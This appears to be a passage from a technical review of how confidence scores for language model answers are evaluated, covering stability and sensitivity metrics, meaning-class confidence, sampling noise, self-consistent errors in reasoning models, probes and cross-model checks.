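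The researchers suggest that a method is more sensitive if it uses information from close to where the model produces the answer. This explanation fits SAPLMA, which takes its input from the end of the answer, and P(IK), which takes its input from the end of the question.

### What the three metrics leave out

The SciQ table lists sequence likelihood before and after Platt scaling, which replaces each score $s$ with $1/(1 + e^{-(as+b)})$, where the slope $a$ and shift $b$ are fitted. With a positive slope, this preserves the ranking of answers, so AUROC stays at 0.68. But it squeezed the scores into a narrower range. Stability rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and sensitivity fell from 0.17 to 0.04, so stability's shortfall from 1 and sensitivity both shrank to about a quarter of their original values.

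If all differences between scores shrink by the same factor, a method looks more stable and less sensitive, even though nothing about its response to form or meaning has changed. This could also explain much of the negative relationship between the stability and sensitivity metrics, which had a Kendall correlation of −0.80 across models and methods.

Dividing sensitivity by the shortfall in stability removes most of the dependence on spread. This ratio is about 2 for sequence likelihood, both before and after Platt scaling, and 6 for P(True). It is 0.6 for the simulated coin flip, which gives a score of 1 with probability equal to the question's chance of a correct answer. The coin flip's sensitivity of 0.18 had looked as good as P(True)'s because random scores for two classes usually differ. The shortfall is close to zero for the most stable methods, so rounding can change their ratios a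 lot.

High robustness and stability values are also less impressive than they look. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so neither metric can fall below 0.5, and the coin flip gets 0.72. Averaging over questions can also hide complete failures. Stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.99 on TriviaQA, but for one question, whose answer is titanium, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model stated a confidence of 1.00 under five of the ten instructions and 0.00 under the other five.

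The robustness test was mild. Xia and colleagues varied the instruction, for example between "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question", but not the question. They also dropped instructions that changed the answer's meaning, which left 64% to 88% of them, depending on the question set. For stated confidence, they separately reworded the follow-up request for a number, using other scales, synonyms for "probability" and verbal labels, and robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

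A more basic fault of sensitivity is that it ignores which answer gets the higher confidence. Xia and colleagues give the example of a question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters stated a confidence of 0.00 in "Concave lens" and "Concave", which are correct, and 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong. These scores are perfectly stable and perfectly sensitive, even though they are the reverse of what they should be. On the same question, SAPLMA gave 1.00 to "Concave" and 0.07 to "Concave lens". The researchers attribute such jumps to SAPLMA's dependence on the last token.

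Answers with different meanings don't always need different confidence scores, either, because they can both be wrong. A score that always matched correctness would have a sensitivity of zero on such a pair. The simulation couldn't show this because it put all wrong answers in one class. In an additional check, Xia and colleagues separated pairs of classes that differed in correctness from pairs that did not. P(True) had a sensitivity of 0.35 on the pairs that differed in correctness and 0.23 on the others. Sequence likelihood had sensitivities of 0.20 and 0.18, so most of its sensitivity has little to do with whether an answer is right.

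Xia and colleagues left out methods based on agreement among samples. They say their metrics need several samples to compute, which makes them incompatible with scores that also need several samples. They add that agreement-based methods wouldn't necessarily do better, since two different answers that are equally frequent would get the same confidence.

A score can ignore form and still respond to meaning, though not in every case. A researcher could estimate the share of each meaning class from one batch of samples and use these shares to score the answers in a second batch. If 70% of samples give the answer 25 and 30% give 40, this score has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.4, the difference between the two shares. If the shares are equal, the sensitivity is zero, but the test is still worth running and the result worth reporting.

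### Confidence defined over meaning classes

Matta and colleagues' tests do include agreement among samples. Matta and colleagues start from a definition of what a confidence score should estimate. Let $[x]$ be the set of all phrasings of a question, $[y]$ the meaning class of an answer, and $A_{[x]}$ the class that is in fact correct. Confidence is the probability

$$c([x],[y]) = P(A_{[x]} = [y]).$$

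Since $c$ depends only on classes, rewording the question or the answer can't change it. Exactly one class is correct, so the values for all classes add up to 1. A score that breaks either rule can't be an accurate estimate of $c$.

The C1 set of tests has three parts. Structural tests check whether scores obey the rules of probability, and invariance tests check whether they change with the wording of the prompt or the answer. The third part measures calibration and AUROC. The main experiments used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and drew 16 samples per prompt. They compared stated confidence, P(True) and the share of samples with the same meaning as the answer, a score named SliCK after an earlier method.

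| Test | Stated confidence | P(True) | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the summed confidences from 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
| Deviation from the product rule | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The sum tests whether a score responds to meaning. Different answers to a factual question exclude each other, so they can't all be likely. The average distance of 5.06 corresponds to a sum of about 6, as if six incompatible answers had each received full confidence. This test needs no correctness labels, and it detects a score that stays close to 1 for every answer, which would pass the stability test.

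Such near-constant scores pass other tests trivially. The product rule concerns questions with two parts, where confidence in the whole should equal confidence in the first part times confidence in the second part given the first. If a model always states a confidence near 1, both sides of the rule are near 1, so the deviation is small whether or not its answers are correct. Near-constant scores also hardly change when someone rewords the prompt. Matta and colleagues report an average shift of 0.025 between two phrasings for the scores crowded near their extremes, compared with 0.163 for the share of samples.

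The result is different for answer wording. Stated confidence and P(True) varied between answers with the same meaning, while the share of samples is the same for all of them by construction. Xia and colleagues measured high stability, but the two studies used different models and questions and summarised variation differently, which may explain the apparent conflict. Matta and colleagues take the gap between the highest and lowest score among equivalent answers. If 15 of 16 equivalent answers score 1 and the last scores 0, the gap is 1.0, but the standard deviation is only 0.24.

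### How much of the shift is chance

Sampling noise can produce part of the 0.163 shift even if the wording has no effect. Suppose the model gives a certain answer with probability 0.5 under both phrasings. Each share, estimated from 16 samples, has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} = 0.125,$$

and the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of $0.125\sqrt{2} = 0.177$. The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 0.14. This is most of the 0.163 that Matta and colleagues found.

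The calculation overstates the noise in their test for two reasons. First, they compared the largest share under each phrasing, whichever answer it belonged to. If a model has two equally likely answers, the larger of the two estimated shares differs by only 0.084 on average between two sets of 16 samples. Second, noise is lower when the model strongly favours one answer and disappears when the model always gives the same one. The typical contribution of chance is probably well below 0.14, but finding out how far below would require repeated sampling from the same prompt.

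Matta and colleagues give conflicting explanations. They attribute the 0.163 shift to drawing separate samples for each prompt, which would make it noise. But they also argue that the violations come from the model, because the spread between phrasings grew from 0.438 to 0.508 across six models when they raised the number of samples from 4 to 16.

The growth in measured spread counts against noise as the main cause in those six models, since four times as many samples should roughly halve the noise. But the spread can also grow with more samples because small batches understate a real effect of wording. The most common answer's share of a small batch tends to be too high, and with a single sample it is always 1, whatever the phrasing. If a model is certain under one phrasing and split evenly between two answers under another, the true gap in confidence is 0.5, but the expected gap is 0.31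 with four samples and 0.40 with 16. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) likewise treats differences between equivalent prompts as a failure to generalise across wordings. It reports that sampling over paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

Chance also affects a C1 test that looks purely logical. A model shouldn't be more confident about a two-part question than about the second part alone with the first part's answer given in the prompt. When confidence was measured as a share of samples, it broke this rule on 31% of questions, while Matta and colleagues report 4.9% for scores crowded near their extremes. Suppose the true confidence is the same in both cases and the model is split evenly between two answers. With 16 samples for each case, chance alone would break the rule 38% of the time if any difference in the wrong direction counts. The 31% therefore isn't a reliable estimate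 of how often the model is incoherent.

### A test that varies form and meaning separately

Researchers can separate the effects of form and meaning by writing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question in the same set of forms, then scoring every combination. The example below does this for the bike-trip problem, with a short and a long version of each answer and four invented scores.

| Score depends on | 25, short | 25, long | 40, short | 40, long |
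|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Length only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Meaning and length | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Meaning only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Three comparisons distinguish these scores. Each measures how often one output scores higher than another, counting ties as half, so rescaling the scores in a way that preserves their order, as Platt scaling does, doesn't change the results.

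| Score depends on | Correct beats wrong, same form | Correct beats wrong, different forms | Short beats long, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Meaning and length | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Meaning only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The score that mixes meaning and length looks perfect when both answers have the same form, but it fails when the correct answer is long and the wrong one is short.

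1. **Collect the answers.** Choose questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and take one answer of each kind. Where possible, get the different forms by prompting the model for them and keeping outputs with the intended answer. Text that someone else has rewritten can have a low token probability simply because the model wouldn't have phrased it that way. People should check a sample of the meanings and grades, since errors by an equivalence judge, or a grader that dislikes long answers, would distort the result.
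2. **Make the three comparisons.** Compute them for each question and then average. Alongside the averages, report the share of questions on which a change of form reverses the order of the correct and wrong answers, so that rare but complete failures stay visible.
3. **Vary the prompt against a repeat.** Score the same answer under several phrasings of the question. If the score involves sampling, draw two separate batches for each phrasing, and compare the difference between phrasings with the difference between batches from the same phrasing.
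4. **Change the question's meaning.** Alter a detail that matters, such as the distance of the second stop, while keeping the old answer. Confidence in that answer should fall, and by more than it changes under paraphrase.
5. **Include scores that should fail.** Run a constant, a coin flip, the output's length and a predictor that uses only the question through the same test. If one of them matches a real method on some comparison, that comparison is no evidence for the method.

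For a score based on agreement, the prompt test should track the share of samples that give one fixed answer, not the share that give whichever answer is most common. Squaring the differences makes it easy to subtract the sampling noise. Suppose the true shares under two phrasings are 0.5 and 0.7, and each is estimated from 16 samples. The squared difference between phrasings averages 0.069, and the squared difference between repeated batches from the same phrasing averages 0.029. Subtracting leaves 0.04, the square of the true difference of 0.2. More samples also reduce the noise, but slowly. Halving it from 0.14 to 0.07 in the earlier example takes 64 samples per batch. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that the number of samples limits how finely an agreement score can vary, so small batches also produce many ties.

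Two studies of model outputs show why both the repeats and the paraphrases are necessary. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often language models used as judges reach the same verdict when a prompt is reworded and when it is repeated exactly. Rewording lowered agreement by 0.034 for judgments of relevance and by 0.181 for judgments of coherence. The effect looked smaller for judges that disagreed with themselves on repeats, so random decoding can hide a dependence on wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) altered medical prompts and found that some of the effects were larger than sampling noise but no larger than those of an ordinary paraphrase. A researcher who compared them only with noise would have mistaken them for responses to meaning.

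## Stable answers that are wrong

If a score passes these tests, wording, length, step order and layout no longer affect it. It then reflects only semantic stability, measured by the share of samples that have the same meaning. That share can be 1 even when the answer is wrong.

Inferring from a high share that an answer is probably correct requires three premises.

| Premise | Claim |
|---|---|
| Correct grouping | Two samples are in the same class exactly when they mean the same |
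| Sampling faithfulness | The share of samples that give an answer equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being correct |
| Accurate belief | Of the answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.9, about 90% are correct, and likewise for other values |

Together they imply that an answer that appears in 90% of samples is correct about 90% of the time.

### How each premise can fail

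Grouping answers can go wrong even when they are single letters. In the data for *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options. Excluding the responses that didn't match any option left four answers.

Matta and colleagues state sampling faithfulness as an explicit assumption because it equates two different kinds of probability. Their confidence $c([x],[y])$ describes uncertainty about which answer is correct. The probability that a sampled response falls in meaning class $[y]$, written $g([x],[y])$, comes from the random choice of tokens. The assumption is that at the temperature used for the test,

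$$g([x],\cdot) = c([x],\cdot) \quad \text{for all } [x].$$

The top answer's share of samples depends on temperature as well as on what the model knows. Suppose the answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives one answer a probability of 0.45 and eleven others 0.05 each. Temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the top answer's share to $0.2025/0.23 = 0.88$. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, so the share can't equal its belief at both temperatures. Temperature can also change which question the model seems more certain about. If a second question has two answers at 0.5 each, its top share is 0.5 at both temperatures, which is higher than the first question's at temperature 1 but much lower at 0.5.

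An answer's position in a list can also raise its share of the samples. A model that picks option C regardless of its content will repeat C in every sample. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) attributes part of the agreement on four-option questions to this effect. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, majority-vote accuracy in Ding's test fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the options were shuffled, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

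Even if the shares match the model's beliefs, the beliefs can be false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer that all the sampled answers match in meaning. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared them by two-way entailment. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Checking for agreement therefore missed a larger share of the larger models' errors. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause, but they didn't test this.

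### High agreement on hard questions

Ding measured how well high agreement predicts correctness. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000. The table shows results for GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. High agreement means at least 80% of the samples gave the same option.

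| Model | Wrong, all questions | Questions with high agreement | Wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement lowered the error rate by only 4 points, compared with 14 for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for reasoning. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other most often but were no more accurate than mini's.

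The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again had higher average agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), although both got 48% right. These models date from April 2025 and lack reasoning training, so their error rates are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

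### Reasoning makes errors more alike

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tests whether reasoning itself makes errors more stable. Qwen3 can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights, so comparing the two modes holds training and model size fixed. The outcome is the collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, it is

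$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For the bike-trip problem, three samples with 40 and one with 45 would give $6/12 = 0.5$.

Reasoning also reduces the number of errors, so the main test uses only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. Too few of the competition problems in AMC met this condition for the larger model.

| Question set | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, off |
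|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| AIME | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC | 0.27 | 0.14 | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

In all nine comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it. Only three of the nine 95% intervals exclude zero, so the evidence is mainly that all nine differences are in the same direction. The comparisons also cover only two models, both from the same family.

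Differences in notation could lower the index on the mathematics sets by making equal wrong answers look different, but they can't explain the same increase on multiple-choice questions, where the answers are letters. The paper also rules out option position because both modes use the same weights and prompt. That argument is weaker, since a trace puts thousands of tokens between the options and the answer, which could change how much position matters.

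Reasoning also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct, from 0.37 to 0.14 on average. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but is more likely to repeat the ones it makes. Agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets.

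### Whether rewording exposes the error

A model may repeat a false answer to one phrasing of a question and answer another phrasing correctly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this with factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five decoding settings, and sorted the questions each model had got wrong into three groups:

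- **Recoverable errors**, where at least one of these conditions produced the correct answer.
- **Persistent errors**, where every condition produced a wrong answer without any sign of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty**, where no condition produced the correct answer but at least one response admitted doubt.

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues used for errors that change with the random seed.

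| Instructions | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also allowed to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Persistent and recoverable errors don't correspond exactly to stable and unstable answers. A persistent error can be a different wrong answer under each paraphrase, which agreement would detect. A recoverable error can be the same wrong answer under nearly every paraphrase. Correct answers were rare, with a median rate of 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama across the 30 paraphrases, so a vote over paraphrases would often still return a wrong answer.

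Allowing models to say "I don't know" removed most of the persistent errors. Under answer-only instructions, a model may repeat one guess because the prompt doesn't let it express doubt. The high agreement among its answers would then be a failure of sampling faithfulness, even though it looks like a firm false belief. The 32% may overstate how readily the models admit doubt, since a single "I don't know" in any condition is enough to put a question in that group.

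Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed, on average, 50% of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 36% of recoverable errors. The 50% figure is a rough estimate because few persistent errors remained and the methods differed widely.

### Stability during reasoning

Another way to measure stability is to see how early a reasoning trace settles on its answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, cut a trace off at some point, let the model complete it $N$ times, and count how many completions end in the original trace's answer $y$:

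$$\text{stable}_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y^{(n)} = y\}.$$

Bachmann and colleagues plotted answer stability for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on one AIME problem each and found similar curves for correct and wrong answers. They conclude that a model can settle on a wrong answer very early. Two problems are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

A larger test measured how late correct answers can become stable. It covered 30 AIME problems with 128 responses each, and kept only correct traces on problems that the model didn't always solve. In 20% of these traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% from Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than 5% of completions reached the correct answer even when they started near the end of the trace. The share of such traces was 5% to 6% for two Llama models and zero for Qwen3-32B. Bachmann and colleagues interpret most of these cases as lucky guesses.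 Low confidence would be reasonable in those cases, even though scoring against the answer key would count it as a mistake.

### Adding token probability or a probe

One response to these failures is to combine agreement with another signal from the same model. Tan and colleagues tested several signals on equal numbers of self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

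| Score | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The low value for semantic entropy follows almost directly from selecting errors on which all samples agree. Those errors have entropy close to zero, while some correct answers vary. The other scores are more informative because the selection doesn't fix their values.

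Token probability adds little, and it brings back the effects of length and wording. It can also need a different weight depending on whether reasoning is on or off. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* fits a linear combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B and gives the answer's log-probability a weight of −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off. The paper interprets this as evidence that high probability predicts error when reasoning is on. A negative weight doesn't show that by itself, because the other five signals may already contain the same information.

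Combining all six signals improved AUROC over agreement alone by an average of 0.012 across the five question sets, but there was no improvement on the four sets not used for fitting. When the signals were used to weight votes, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin. Weighting cannot change the outcome when all samples agree on a wrong answer.

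Ding averaged the ranks from agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. The average had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.30, compared with 0.31 for agreement alone. Calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.13, but this may come from the change of scale, because averaged ranks centre on about 0.5 and the model got about half of GPQA questions right.

Of these signals, a probe adds the most, and it can flag an answer even when every sample repeats it. But its score can also depend on how the answer is worded. SAPLMA, the probe that Xia and colleagues tested, gave very different scores to "Concave" and "Concave lens".

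### Comparing different models

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The larger model may have known more of the answers, so the low overlap doesn't show that the two models' errors are unrelated.

To use this difference, they have a second model process the question and the first model's answer, and train a probe on its internal state. If $s_M$ and $s_V$ are the error scores from the two models' probes, the combined score is

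$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V,$$

with $\lambda$ chosen on validation data. For self-consistent errors, average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 with training on the same question set and from 0.75 to 0.83 with training on the other.

Much of the gain can come from the second model being larger. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874, and the two combined scored 0.879. Combining added more over the better single probe when the second model was small. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.813 alone and 0.845 when combined with Qwen's own probe.

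Models from different companies can share mistakes. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance, at least for the two smaller of three Claude models. Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would be.

Comparing the two models' answers directly also makes them harder to group, because one model may write "25" where the other writes a paragraph. The two-model probe avoids this comparison, but each of its parts still processes the answer's wording.

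### Checking against outside evidence

Outside evidence can contradict an answer that every sample and every model repeats. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only methods that supply external knowledge corrected a clearly meaningful share of persistent errors, about 20%. Methods that act during generation or check the output afterwards corrected almost none. Even with external knowledge, the models corrected persistent errors less often than recoverable ones. Kim and colleagues suggest the added text may not contain the missing fact. These figures measure corrected answers, so they don't show how well outside evidence would work as a confidence score.

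Retrieving evidence can reintroduce surface effects at two points. A reworded question may retrieve different passages. A program then has to decide whether a passage supports the answer, which is another entailment test, between a short answer and a long text.

Some answers can be checked in a way that depends very little on wording. In the bike-trip problem, the three parts of the journey must add up to 60 miles. An answer of 40 gives 20 + 40 + 15 = 75, so a program can reject it even if every sample gives it. The program needs only the final number, though someone must first translate the problem into the right equation.
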